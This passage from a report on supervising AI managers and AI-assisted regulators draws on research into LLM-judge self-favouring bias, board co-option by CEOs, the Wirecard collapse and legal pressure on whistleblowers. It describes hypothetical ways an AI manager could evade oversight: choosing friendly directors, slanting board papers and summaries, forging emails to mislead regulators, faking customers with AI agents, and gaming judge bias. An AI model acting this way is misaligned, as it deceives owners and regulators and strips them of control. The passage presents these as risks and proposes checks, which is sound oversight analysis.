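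The developer could also weaken oversight by accident when it changes the tool. Suppose a labor agency uses a model to pick out the most serious of 50,000 complaints a year, and an update makes the model slightly less likely to flag complaints about automated firing. The agency would open fewer investigations into AI-run employers, and its inspectors might conclude that conditions had improved.

Caputo wants agencies to keep a file on each AI system that records its purpose, tests and versions, and to follow a formal process when an update effectively changes a rule. Courts would then give more weight to decisions by agencies that had audited their AI tools properly. These measures would make the agency in the example more likely to notice the change. The choice of auditor would also become very important, because a lenient audit could protect a bad decision in court.

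AI judges can also be biased toward text from their own model or its relatives. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues compared AI and human verdicts on chatbot answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and an early Claude model favored its own by about 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of a general bias.

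*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides stronger evidence. Models trained to better recognize their own writing also came to prefer it more. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also favored models trained on text written by the judge or by a related model. All of these experiments used models much weaker than today's, so the size of the bias may have changed.

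Even a small bias could matter if an agency uses a pass mark. Suppose an agency's AI scores companies' safety plans out of 100, a plan needs 70 to pass, and the AI adds three points to plans written by its own model family. A plan that deserves 68 would pass with 71 if a model from that family wrote it, but fail otherwise. An AI-run company could discover the bias by submitting plans for several of its sites, each written by a different model, and comparing the scores.

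The agency could have models from several developers score each plan and have people check a random sample. Using several models would help only if they don't share a bias, which is hard to guarantee when developers train new models on text that other models wrote. The human check would be more reliable, as long as the agency still employs people who can judge a safety plan without the AI's help.

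## How managers shape the boards that supervise them

Owners who can't watch a company themselves usually rely on a board of directors, which hires, pays and can dismiss the chief executive. But chief executives influence who joins the board and what it reads, so a board can come to depend on the manager it supervises. The research covers human chief executives, mostly at large US companies.

### Why success weakens supervision

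Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, modelled the board's independence as something that directors and the chief executive negotiate. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe the steps:

1. The board sees the company's results and revises its opinion of the chief executive.
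2. It either hires a replacement or bargains with the chief executive over pay and over who will fill empty seats.
3. The resulting board decides whether to pay for more information about the chief executive's ability, such as a detailed review. A more independent board is more likely to do so.
4. If the review goes badly, the board can still dismiss the chief executive.

A review can only increase chief executives' risk of losing their jobs, so they want directors who won't order one. After poor results, the board can refuse to appoint such directors and hire a new chief executive. After excellent results, a replacement would probably do worse, so the chief executive can ask for such directors in return for staying.

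In the model, boards give up scrutiny more readily than money. Each extra dollar of the manager's pay costs the company a dollar, while a small cut in scrutiny from the board's preferred level costs very little. Suppose a board thinks 20 days of checking a year is ideal, and that missing this by d days costs the company $1,000 × d². Dropping one day costs $1,000, but dropping ten costs $100,000. The model has only one round of bargaining, but in practice the bargaining could happen again. If new directors regard 19 days as ideal, cutting to 18 would also seem to them to cost only $1,000. After ten such cuts, the successive boards would think they had given up $10,000 in total, while the first board would put the loss at $100,000.

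Outperforming wouldn't necessarily give an AI manager the power over its board that a successful human gains by being hard to replace. Owners who can rent the same model elsewhere can replace the AI with another copy. The AI would be harder to replace if it had years of notes on suppliers and staff that a new copy couldn't use, so the owners should keep their own copy of those notes.

Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value*, estimated a similar bargaining model and found that most of the surplus went into the chief executive's pay. An AI manager with bargaining power would have no use for pay, so it might ask for less supervision instead.

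After five good years, directors may decide to stop paying for reviews of an AI manager without the manager having to ask. This is fairly sensible with a human manager, whose abilities change slowly. But an AI manager can change overnight when its developer updates the model, and five good years under the old version are weaker evidence of how the new one will perform.

### Small changes in formal independence

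Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, tested the bargaining theory on US companies from 1920 to 2011. As the theory predicts, boards became more independent when a new chief executive arrived and less independent the longer that executive stayed, especially after good performance.

However, the share of independent directors fell by only 0.15 percentage points per year, according to Graham (2017), *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, which summarizes an earlier version. At that rate, a chief executive with a ten-person board would need 67 years to replace one independent director with one who wasn't. The decline disappeared after regulators and stock exchanges tightened the rules in 2002 and 2003, but long-serving chief executives then became more likely to also chair the board.

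Investors seem to think some powerful chief executives stay too long. When a powerful chief executive died or left because of serious illness, the company's share price did 2.0% to 3.1% better over the five days around the news than when the same happened to a less powerful one.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

A chief executive can also gain influence over the board without making it formally less independent. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied 766 appointments of outside directors at Fortune 500 companies in the mid-1990s. When the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or there was no such committee, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. Share prices reacted less favorably to new independent directors if the chief executive had helped choose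 them, which suggests investors doubted their independence.

Stock exchanges have since limited the chief executive's direct role in nominations. But *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) argues that chief executives keep some influence, because they still approve the list of candidates and shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. The paper therefore counts a director as co-opted if he or she joined after the current chief executive took office.

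In data on about 1,500 large US companies from 1996 to 2010, 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted, meaning they joined the board after the chief executive took office. The independent share stayed about the same however long a chief executive had served, but the co-opted share kept rising as new independent directors replaced earlier ones. This may partly explain why Graham and colleagues found such a small change.

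Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. When the co-opted share rose by 32 percentage points, or about three directors on a board of ten:

- the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's forced departure weakened by almost two-thirds
- the chief executive's pay rose by 7%, or about $345,000 a year
- the company's capital spending rose by 3%.

Among co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, the formally independent ones supervised no better than the others. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were associated with lower chief executive pay and a stronger link between poor returns and dismissal. The measure of dismissal is crude, though, because it counts every chief executive who left before age 60 as forced out.

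A 2002 stock exchange rule requiring companies to have a majority of independent directors offers a partial test of cause and effect. Companies that fell short added independent directors, all of whom joined under the current chief executive, so a rule meant to strengthen boards also made them more co-opted. At those companies, co-option was still associated with higher pay. The result for dismissals was only borderline significant, and the effect on capital spending was no longer clear.

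An AI manager doesn't retire, so its board could become almost entirely co-opted. If a tenth of directors leave each year, then after ten years 65% of the board will have joined since the AI took over, and after 20 years 88% will have. This matters only if the AI influences the appointments, because a director whom the owners found and chose without its help has no particular reason to be loyal to it.

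### Friendships that the rules don't count

Tung (2011) explains in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* that under US stock exchange rules, only financial and family ties automatically stop a director from counting as independent. Eleven of Enron's 14 directors were independent when it collapsed.

Tung also describes a lawsuit against directors of the software company Oracle. Oracle asked two Stanford professors to decide whether the case should continue. The defendants included a third Stanford professor, who had taught one of the two, and two major donors to the university. In 2003 a Delaware court refused to accept that the two professors were independent, though they might still have met the stock exchange's definition of independence.

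Weaker ties may matter too. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied the boards of 100 of the largest US companies from 1996 to 2005. They looked for social ties between directors and the chief executive, such as a shared university, military service, home region, academic field or industry. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when directors with social ties were no longer counted as independent. At the drug distributor Cardinal Health, 10 of the 13 directors were formally independent in 2000, but only five of those 10 had no social tie to the chief executive. One of the others had given the chief executive's son a job.

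Chief executives earned $3.3 million less on average at companies whose boards met the stricter definition. Average pay was $12.8 million. The extra pay at the other companies went with worse results later. Hwang and Kim say complexity can't explain those results, even if more complex companies need both a friendlier board and a better-paid chief executive.

*External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Fracassi and Tate, 2012) looked for closer connections between chief executives and directors, such as earlier jobs at the same company or active roles in the same charity. More powerful chief executives were more likely to get new directors they already knew. Companies with many such connections also made more acquisitions, and their bids cost shareholders an average of $473 million each, $354 million more than other companies' bids.

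A struggling company might change its board for many reasons, so Fracassi and Tate also used the deaths and retirements of independent directors. The departing director was connected to the chief executive in 151 cases and unconnected in 816. The company's market value, relative to its assets, rose about 7% more after a connected director left than after an unconnected one left. This result is borderline significant, and just 17 of the connected directors had died. The rise also began in the year before the departure, perhaps because some directors were already too ill to take part.

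Existing tests of independence would find no ties between a director and an AI manager, but the two might share an opinion. An AI that helped find board candidates could favor people who had publicly argued that AI managers need little supervision, and all of them could pass these tests.

### What the board gets to read

Most directors have other jobs and know the company mainly through what its managers send them. Adams and colleagues doubt that boards can directly detect wrongdoing by managers, and say boards probably depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press.

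Whoever prepares a board meeting has a good deal of power. They can put a doubtful acquisition last on the agenda, with ten minutes left to discuss it. In the papers, they can present one option in detail and dismiss the alternatives in a sentence. They can also send the papers the night before, which leaves directors time to read them but not to check them.

Accurate figures can mislead as well. Suppose a chain has 30 care homes, and each recorded 100 falls by residents last year. This year, 27 homes each record five fewer falls and the other three each record 40 more. The total drops from 3,000 to 2,985, so managers can truthfully report an improvement to the board even though something is badly wrong at three homes.

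Directors may also keep their doubts to themselves. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Warther in which each director privately forms a view of the chief executive, and a director who speaks up risks losing their seat if most of the others disagree. Several directors could have the same worry without knowing that the others share it.

A tougher board doesn't necessarily learn more. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modelled a chief executive who gets better advice by telling the board more, but also gives it more to object to. In a simplified version, the chief executive shares a plan if

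A > p × L

where A is what the advice is worth to the chief executive, p is the chance that the informed board blocks the plan, and L is what the chief executive loses if it does. Suppose A is $300,000 and L is $1 million. A friendly board that blocks 20% of plans creates an expected loss of $200,000, so the chief executive tells it everything. A board that blocks 50% creates an expected loss of $500,000, so the chief executive says as little as possible, and the tougher board ends up knowing less.

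The threat of dismissal can distort decisions too. In a model by Dominguez-Martinez and others that Adams and colleagues discuss, the chief executive knows whether a project is good and the board does not. If the board dismisses any chief executive who never starts a project, a weak one will start a bad project to keep the job. The board can remove this temptation by promising to keep the chief executive, but it may then be keeping a poor manager.

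If the manager is an AI, the owners could avoid part of the problem by letting directors read the company's records themselves, so that the AI doesn't decide what the directors learn. This would work less well if the AI also wrote the records.

### The case for friendly boards

If Adams and Ferreira are right, some companies do better with directors who are close to management. *Network connections within committees and board governance effectiveness* (2022) cites some studies finding that connections to the chief executive improve a board's advice and others finding that they weaken its supervision. Fracassi and Tate add that a chief executive may know which acquaintances are capable, and that hiring them saves the cost of a search. Some directors are also useful for reasons unrelated to supervision, such as the political contacts of a former member of Congress.

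Replacing directors is also normal, because people retire and a company that moves into a new business needs directors who understand it. After 12 years in office, a chief executive will have a largely co-opted board even without ever suggesting a candidate. Coles and colleagues tried to control for time in office, and their main results held.

Adams and colleagues warn against assuming that a company with a weak-looking board would do better with a stronger one, since the company may have chosen that board to suit its circumstances. For example, after a chief executive has put years of work into the company, a strong board might use the threat of dismissal to cut their pay. A chief executive who expected this would work less hard. This argument applies poorly to an AI manager, which has no pay to lose.

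The argument about advice may be stronger. Tung describes research by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, who found that adding independent directors made companies more valuable where outsiders could easily learn about the business, and less valuable where they couldn't. AI could make a company much easier for outsiders to understand, because a director could search its records directly instead of waiting for a report. Independent directors might then be more useful at an AI-run company than at a human-run one, if the manager doesn't control what they find.

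### An AI that writes, summarizes and recommends

An AI manager could draft the board's papers, summarize them for directors and suggest candidates for empty seats. Human chief executives influence all three tasks, but finance staff, a company secretary and a search firm usually do much of the work, and any of them might notice that something is missing. If AI replaces these people, fewer humans could object.

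Suppose an AI that runs 30 care homes sends its board 400 pages of papers. Reading them at two minutes a page would take more than 13 hours, so most directors would rely on the AI's summary. A director could have a different company's AI summarize the papers, which would help if the first summary was slanted. But if the papers give only the total number of falls, no summary can show that three of the homes are dangerous. When a board seat opens, the AI could recommend someone who rarely asks for more detail, and the board would then ask fewer questions about the next set of papers.

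The AI might do all this without trying to mislead anyone. If directors praise short, positive papers and the AI learns from their reactions, it could gradually stop reporting bad news.

Luna, Andon Market's AI manager, already has a little of this power, because it decides which problems to refer to Andon Labs. But people there can look at the shop's systems at any time, which a part-time director of a large company usually can't do.

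### Taking board elections away from management

Owners can stop a manager from influencing board appointments by giving the decision to someone else. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 for a related purpose, to make the board answer to more than the shareholders' financial interests. The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, and they elect a majority of its directors.

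Critics have questioned the independence and power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic chose the first trustees. In 2023 it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and critics objected that it had not said how large. If investors can remove a safeguard when it becomes expensive, the public may lose it when it is most needed. But if nobody could change the trust, there would be no remedy for trustees who performed badly.

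A similar trust could stop an AI manager from choosing its own supervisors, but it wouldn't stop the AI from controlling what they read. If the trustees judged directors by reports the AI had written, the AI could still influence elections by praising the directors it preferred. The trust would therefore need a small staff of its own with access to the company's records.

### Signs to look for

A director or owner could watch for the following signs. All of them also occur at well-run companies.

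| Sign | Innocent explanation | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Every new director came from the AI's shortlist | The AI searched more widely than a person could | Ask someone else to draw up a second list |
| Directors who question the AI tend to leave | Their terms ended or they took other jobs | Have the owners interview them privately |
| Papers arrive later or get much longer | The company has grown, or outside figures came late | Compare when the figures were ready with when the board received them |
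| A measure disappears after it gets worse | A better measure has replaced it | Ask for both measures for a year |
| The board reviews the AI less often after good results | Earlier reviews found nothing and cost money | Hold an unannounced review, especially after a model update |

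## Wirecard and the German financial regulator

Wirecard, a company based near Munich, processed card payments for online shops. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably didn't exist. Journalists had questioned its accounts for five years. In 2019 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned investors from placing new bets that Wirecard's shares would fall and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

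People ran Wirecard, so its lessons for AI managers are inferences. The case is unusually well documented because a parliamentary inquiry obtained internal emails and questioned about 100 witnesses.

### A business that was hard to check

A shop that accepts cards needs an acquirer, a licensed company that collects the customer's money through the card network and passes it to the shop. Wirecard's subsidiary, Wirecard Bank, was licensed to do this in Europe. Outside the EU, Wirecard had no licence of its own, so it said partner companies processed the payments there. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, describes the arrangement. Wirecard counted all the fees from these transactions as its own revenue. It also promised to cover the partners' losses, and said trustees held cash for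 this purpose in special accounts.

The shops dealt with the partners, and the trustees supposedly held the cash, so an auditor could confirm little of this business from Wirecard's own records. The company's reported revenue grew from €272 million in 2010 to €2 billion in 2018.

### Warnings from 2015 to 2018

The Financial Times (FT) began a blog series called "House of Wirecard" in April 2015. In one post, the FT asked why Wirecard was paying about €330 million for a group of Indian payment businesses whose main assets had been worth €46 million a year earlier. The newspaper later suspected round-tripping, in which a company sends out money that a third party then uses to buy something from the company, so that the money comes back looking like sales.

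In February 2016 an unknown research firm called Zatarra accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering, and the share price fell by 25%. The people behind Zatarra were short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Short sellers profit when bad news lowers the price, whether or not the news is true. BaFin investigated the people behind Zatarra for market manipulation.

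The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body with a public mandate, had first responsibility for checking Wirecard's accounts. It was already examining the 2014 accounts, selected by rotation, when a whistleblower wrote to it in September 2016. Three months later it closed the examination without finding an error. It didn't select any of the next three years' accounts when they came out. In September 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies.

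### The ban and the criminal complaint

On January 30, 2019, the FT reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged and backdated contracts. By February 15 the share price had dropped from €167 to about €100. Three days later BaFin banned opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. The law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *BaFin publishes short selling ban in Wirecard AG* that BaFin had never used this EU power before.

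BaFin's *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019) gives the official reasons for the short-selling ban. Short positions had risen along with the negative articles, Wirecard was important to the economy, and a further fall in its share price could damage confidence in the German market. The document mentions the allegation of manipulated accounts only as a cause of the earlier fall in the price.

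EU law gave ESMA 24 hours to assess the plan, and ESMA agreed to it. But its *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019) treated the price fall and the short selling as a threat to confidence provided that "fundamental information" about Wirecard had not caused them. Nobody had yet established whether the FT's report was true.

BaFin had asked FREP on February 15 to examine the accounts for the first half of 2018, but it didn't announce this. Many investors therefore took the ban as a sign that BaFin thought the reports were false. According to a German book on the case, quoted by the Dutch investors' association VEB (2021), this message did much more harm than the ban itself.

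The FT kept reporting, and on March 29 it questioned whether the partners' customers and revenue existed. On April 10 BaFin filed its complaint with Munich prosecutors, accusing traders and two journalists of market manipulation. Two weeks later the FT reported that three obscure partners had supplied 95% of Wirecard's operating profit (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) in 2016. The next day Wirecard published its 2018 accounts, which its auditor, EY, had approved without reservation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists only in September 2020, after the company had collapsed.

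### The tip behind the ban

BaFin's published reasons omitted something that one of its officials later called decisive. The evidence comes from *Entwurf Abschlussbericht 3. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021), a draft dissenting report that the opposition parties FDP, Linke and Grüne wrote on the parliamentary inquiry. The parties had a political interest in blaming the government, but they quote testimony and documents at length.

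On the morning of February 15, 2019, a senior Munich prosecutor telephoned Wirecard's lawyer, who had tried to reach her the night before. She then sent BaFin a fax relaying a claim by Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, that Bloomberg was demanding €6 million from the company. Marsalek said that if Wirecard didn't pay, Bloomberg would accept an offer from the Financial Times and join the negative coverage. In the fax, the prosecutor also warned of a new attack by short sellers that day.

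The story was false. It could be true only if journalists at two of the world's leading financial news organizations were corrupt, and its main witness was an executive of the company under suspicion. Marie Christine Geilfus, a BaFin official who helped write the ban, testified that she didn't think BaFin would have issued it in this form without the prosecutor's information. BaFin probably gave the story more weight because it came from a prosecutor, but the prosecutor had only repeated what the company's lawyer told her.

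BaFin was also ready to believe Wirecard. Jochem Damberg, one of its banking supervisors, recalled that Wirecard's finance chief had once phoned to complain about the falling share price and wanted BaFin to intervene. Damberg emailed colleagues in securities supervision that hedge funds might be responsible. But he didn't forward a 2016 memo in which an official at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had summarized the Financial Times's articles and raised questions about them. He said he thought his colleagues already knew about the allegations.

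In a 2016 memo, BaFin had told the finance ministry that the people suspected of manipulating Wirecard's shares were mostly Israeli and British, and might be an "insider ring". The three parties see this as evidence of prejudice against Jews and the British. They argue that officials saw a German technology champion under attack from foreign speculators. The memo is strong evidence that BaFin thought this way about the short sellers in 2016, but it is harder to know how much this contributed to the ban three years later.

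### The missing money

In October 2019 the FT published internal documents that listed 34 customers of one partner, Al Alam in Dubai. Eight had already gone out of business when Wirecard credited them with transactions, and 15 told the newspaper they had never heard of Al Alam. Wirecard then hired the accounting firm KPMG to carry out a special audit. FREP, which was still examining the accounts, decided to wait for the result.

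KPMG reported in April 2020 that it had found evidence of €85 million in payments from two partners, but that Wirecard couldn't provide bank statements for trustee accounts supposed to hold €1 billion. Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. On June 2, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against Wirecard itself for misleading investors about the audit.

On June 16 EY told Wirecard that the banks named as holding €1.9 billion of its money had said the confirmations were forged. Wirecard admitted on June 22 that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency three days later. Marsalek fled and is still missing.

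### Divided responsibility

BaFin and the Bundesbank had decided that Wirecard's parent company was not a financial holding company. They treated it as a technology business, and BaFin's banking supervisors were responsible only for Wirecard Bank. The district government of Lower Bavaria was responsible for supervising the parent's defenses against money laundering.

To justify the ban, however, BaFin stressed how closely Wirecard was tied to the financial system. Geilfus testified that neither the parent nor the bank alone met the legal test, but that the group did because of its many connections. The three parties think this was wrong and the ban unlawful, because the EU rules were meant for threats to the whole financial system.

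FREP had about 15 examiners for all of Germany's listed companies, and companies took part voluntarily. Its president, Edgar Ernst, told the inquiry that FREP lacked the forensic skills and legal powers to investigate fraud. BaFin could take over an examination if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. But ESMA found that FREP had sent BaFin too little information to judge that work, partly because of confidentiality rules. FREP and BaFin also disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud.

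These rules only partly excuse FREP and BaFin. FREP was supposed to look for warning signs in the press under its own selection method, but ESMA found that it had missed or discounted the international coverage of Wirecard between 2016 and 2018. Inside BaFin, the team responsible for accounts didn't always hear about relevant articles or complaints.

### EY's audits

EY approved Wirecard's accounts year after year. The three parties criticize EY for relying on the company's explanations instead of insisting on conclusive proof, even as the irregularities grew. Cansel Kiziltepe, a government lawmaker, similarly said that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud," according to the Daily Herald.

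Wirecard also deceived EY by giving it forged documents, and EY eventually exposed the forgery. But the banks' answers in June 2020 show the value of getting evidence directly from an outside source. Wirecard paid EY, but companies normally pay their auditors, so that alone can't explain why this audit failed when most don't.

In 2023 Germany's audit oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. EY could keep its existing clients. The body also fined five individual auditors. EY's fine was tiny for a firm of its size, so the ban was probably the more serious penalty.

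### Wirecard's political contacts

Wirecard hired several former politicians and officials, many from the Christian Social Union, the Bavarian party in Chancellor Angela Merkel's governing alliance. They included former defense minister Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, former intelligence services coordinator Klaus-Dieter Fritsche, and a former head of Bavaria's police.

In November 2018 Dorothee Bär, a minister of state in the chancellery, visited Wirecard and suggested that Merkel meet its chief executive, Markus Braun. Merkel agreed in principle, but her office declined in January because of her schedule and instead offered a meeting with her economic adviser, which Wirecard canceled.

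The company had more success with its plans for China. In January 2019 a joint statement by the German and Chinese governments included a passage that would help Wirecard enter the Chinese market. On February 21, three days after the ban, the finance ministry's state secretary for international finance asked to be kept informed so that he could intervene if China broke its promises. In September Guttenberg spoke to Merkel for 45 minutes and asked her adviser to support Wirecard's purchase of AllScore, a Chinese payments company. Merkel raised the purchase on a trip to China a few days later. The Daily Herald reported that she told the inquiry Wirecard had received no special treatment.

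Much of this was ordinary export promotion, since governments often help national companies abroad. The problem was that the finance ministry also supervised BaFin, which was supposed to check whether the company's accounts were accurate.

### What the official reviews found

ESMA found that BaFin had sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard, some of them before BaFin took the actions they described. ESMA saw no evidence that the ministry had influenced those actions, but it couldn't rule out such influence because it had no full record of telephone calls between BaFin and the ministry.

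It also learned that a small proportion of staff in BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020. This team investigated manipulation and supplied information to the people checking accounts. BaFin said a manager had reviewed each trade, but the agency kept no up-to-date record of what its staff owned. No one in the team responsible for accounts had traded Wirecard shares.

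ESMA's review focused on how the authorities had supervised the accounts. It did not assess the ban, which is a significant gap because ESMA itself had approved it. ESMA did criticize both bodies for failing to follow up on press reports, so BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investor group, went too far in complaining that ESMA hadn't looked into how BaFin handled the FT's warnings. But ESMA didn't examine the complaint against the journalists.

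The finance minister, Olaf Scholz, at first defended the authorities. On the same day that BaFin's president called the case a "disaster", Scholz said they had done their job, according to Hauer (2020) in *Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020*, a speech to the German parliament. The inquiry's final report criticized the finance ministry and the auditors, according to DW's *Wirecard probe* (2021). Scholz was running for chancellor at the time, and BloombergQuint's *German siege mentality blamed for failures in Wirecard scandal* said opposition parties were trying to draw attention to his ministry's failures.

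### Reforms and the trial

BaFin's president and the head of its securities division, who had signed the ban, both lost their posts in early 2021. A new law made BaFin directly responsible for checking accounts and let it search companies, and FREP's role ended that December. The law also restricted BaFin employees' trading, made listed companies change auditors at least every ten years and increased auditors' liability.

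These reforms deal well with divided responsibility. An agency that can demand bank statements might have uncovered the fraud in 2019. The reforms do less to stop an agency from believing a company's false story, and a single agency's mistake can now affect both the market investigation and the examination of the accounts. Germany also introduced a lobbying register, but the three parties objected that it wouldn't record how lobbyists had influenced particular laws.

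Braun has been on trial in Munich with two other former managers since December 2022, and says Marsalek deceived him. In September 2026 the judges called his claim to be a victim baseless, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug*. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that the verdict is due on January 14, 2027, and that Braun wants to speak for a full day first. Moechel's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (2026) puts the damage from the collapse at about €24 billion. About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

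### Capture, incompetence or honest belief

BaFin's short-selling ban is easiest to explain if the agency honestly believed that short sellers were manipulating the market. It had suspected this since 2016, prosecutors had recently sought a penalty in the 2016 case, and short positions did rise around the time of the FT's articles. ESMA also found the pattern suspicious. BaFin asked for an examination of Wirecard's accounts before issuing the ban, and in April 2019 it fined the company €1.52 million for earlier breaches of reporting rules. An agency that only wanted to protect Wirecard would have had little reason to do either.

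BaFin did little to test its belief that the report of fraud at Wirecard was false. A true report would also have led investors to bet against the shares, so the rise in short positions couldn't show whether it was false. BaFin needed to find out whether Wirecard's contracts and customers were real, but it gave that job to a body that couldn't investigate fraud.

Incompetence and badly designed rules explain much of the failure to check Wirecard's accounts, but they explain the ban on short selling less well. BaFin could act quickly when it thought Wirecard was the victim. It worked through a weekend to prepare the ban and, according to the three parties, overcame strong opposition.

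The best evidence for capture is that the finance ministry promoted Wirecard in China while supervising BaFin, the regulator. BaFin employees' trading in Wirecard shares is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that these employees influenced the short-selling ban or even that they all stood to gain from a higher share price. The known lobbying was mostly about China, and much of it came after the ban. No evidence has emerged that anyone at BaFin received a bribe or a promise of a job in return for the ban.

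Sunstein's idea of epistemic capture, in which a regulator gets its view of the facts from the industry, fits the case much better. Officials captured in this way could sincerely think they were protecting the market while relying on a story that Marsalek had invented.

### What an observer could have seen

By the end of 2019, FT readers could have known about the strange price of the Indian businesses, the dependence on three partners and the customers who had never heard of Al Alam. BaFin's ban was also public, and its text did not say whether the accounts were accurate. None of this proved fraud, since an honest company can also face false accusations, but it justified asking the banks about the money.

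The fax, the finance chief's phone call, the staff trading and most of the contacts with the chancellery became public only after the collapse. The inquiry could demand documents and question officials, which outside observers couldn't do. The signs of fraud were much easier to see than the reasons the regulator had sided with the company.

### If an AI had run Wirecard

Marsalek's story reached BaFin through a lawyer and a prosecutor. An AI manager could invent a similar story, forge emails to support it, and send versions to several authorities. If the authorities then shared what they had received, each might mistake the others' reports for independent confirmation. An agency could guard against this by recording where each claim first came from.

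An AI could also make fake customers more convincing. The FT exposed Al Alam partly by contacting the companies on its customer list. Its reporters also visited the partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines, and found them tiny or nonexistent. AI agents could answer calls and emails on behalf of hundreds of invented customers, which would make in-person visits and bank confirmations more important.

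The judges didn't believe Braun's claim that his own manager had deceived him. A similar claim from the owner of an AI-run company could well be true, because the AI might have written every report the owner read, including the one that dismissed the critics as manipulators.

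## Legal pressure on journalists, short sellers and whistleblowers

The two journalists whom BaFin reported to prosecutors had seen signs of fraud at Wirecard that its auditor and regulators missed. Auditors and regulators have a duty to look for fraud, but other people uncover much of it, and a company can sue, threaten or dismiss them.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; journal version 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had set the scandal in motion, which was not always the person who became famous for it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

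The companies' own managers and boards revealed about a third of the frauds. These groups were first to reveal most of the other 152:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as aviation or drug agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |

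Journalists mattered more in the biggest cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose to 24%. The figure for short sellers is partly a guess. They rarely announce themselves, so Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against a company rose far above their usual level before the news broke.

Employees learn about fraud in their normal work, while short sellers have to search for it. But of the employees who blew the whistle and whose names came out, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud was exposed by someone else. Only journalists seemed to benefit, as their careers went somewhat better than those of colleagues in similar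 jobs.

Financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. US law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million or more. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies did not face a larger share of frivolous lawsuits as a result. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had led more employees to come forward.

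Like the studies of enforcement, this study covers only frauds that were discovered, so the 17% figure doesn't measure how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

### How a lawsuit can work without winning

Someone who files a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, aims to silence a critic through cost and fear rather than to win. Suppose a blogger accurately reports that residents keep falling at a chain of care homes, and the chain sues her for libel. The chain would lose at trial, but it expects to lose $300,000 in business because of the article, and filing a claim costs only $10,000. Going to trial would cost each side $200,000, and in most US cases each side pays its own lawyers whoever wins.

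The article earns the blogger $5,000. She would lose that money by taking it down, but she would lose $200,000 by fighting the lawsuit, even if she won. The chain can drop the case if she fights, so it risks $10,000 for a chance to save $300,000. Suing is profitable for the chain if she is more than about 3% likely to give in.

Anti-SLAPP laws usually let the critic ask a judge to dismiss the case early, and make the claimant pay the critic's legal fees if the judge agrees. Suppose this stage costs each side $20,000 and judges dismiss 90% of such cases. The blogger's expected cost of fighting falls from $200,000 to $22,000, because she has a 10% chance of paying for both the request and a trial. If she fights and the judge dismisses the case, the chain loses $50,000 instead of $10,000, so suing now pays only if she has more than a roughly 15% chance of giving in.

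Even so, $22,000 is more than the article earned, so a blogger who cared only about money would still take it down. The law therefore mostly helps critics who have another reason to keep going.

### Theranos

Theranos, a private company in California, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. Its own device could do only a few of the tests, and not reliably, so the company ran most of them on machines bought from other manufacturers. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed this, describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) how Theranos treated its critics.

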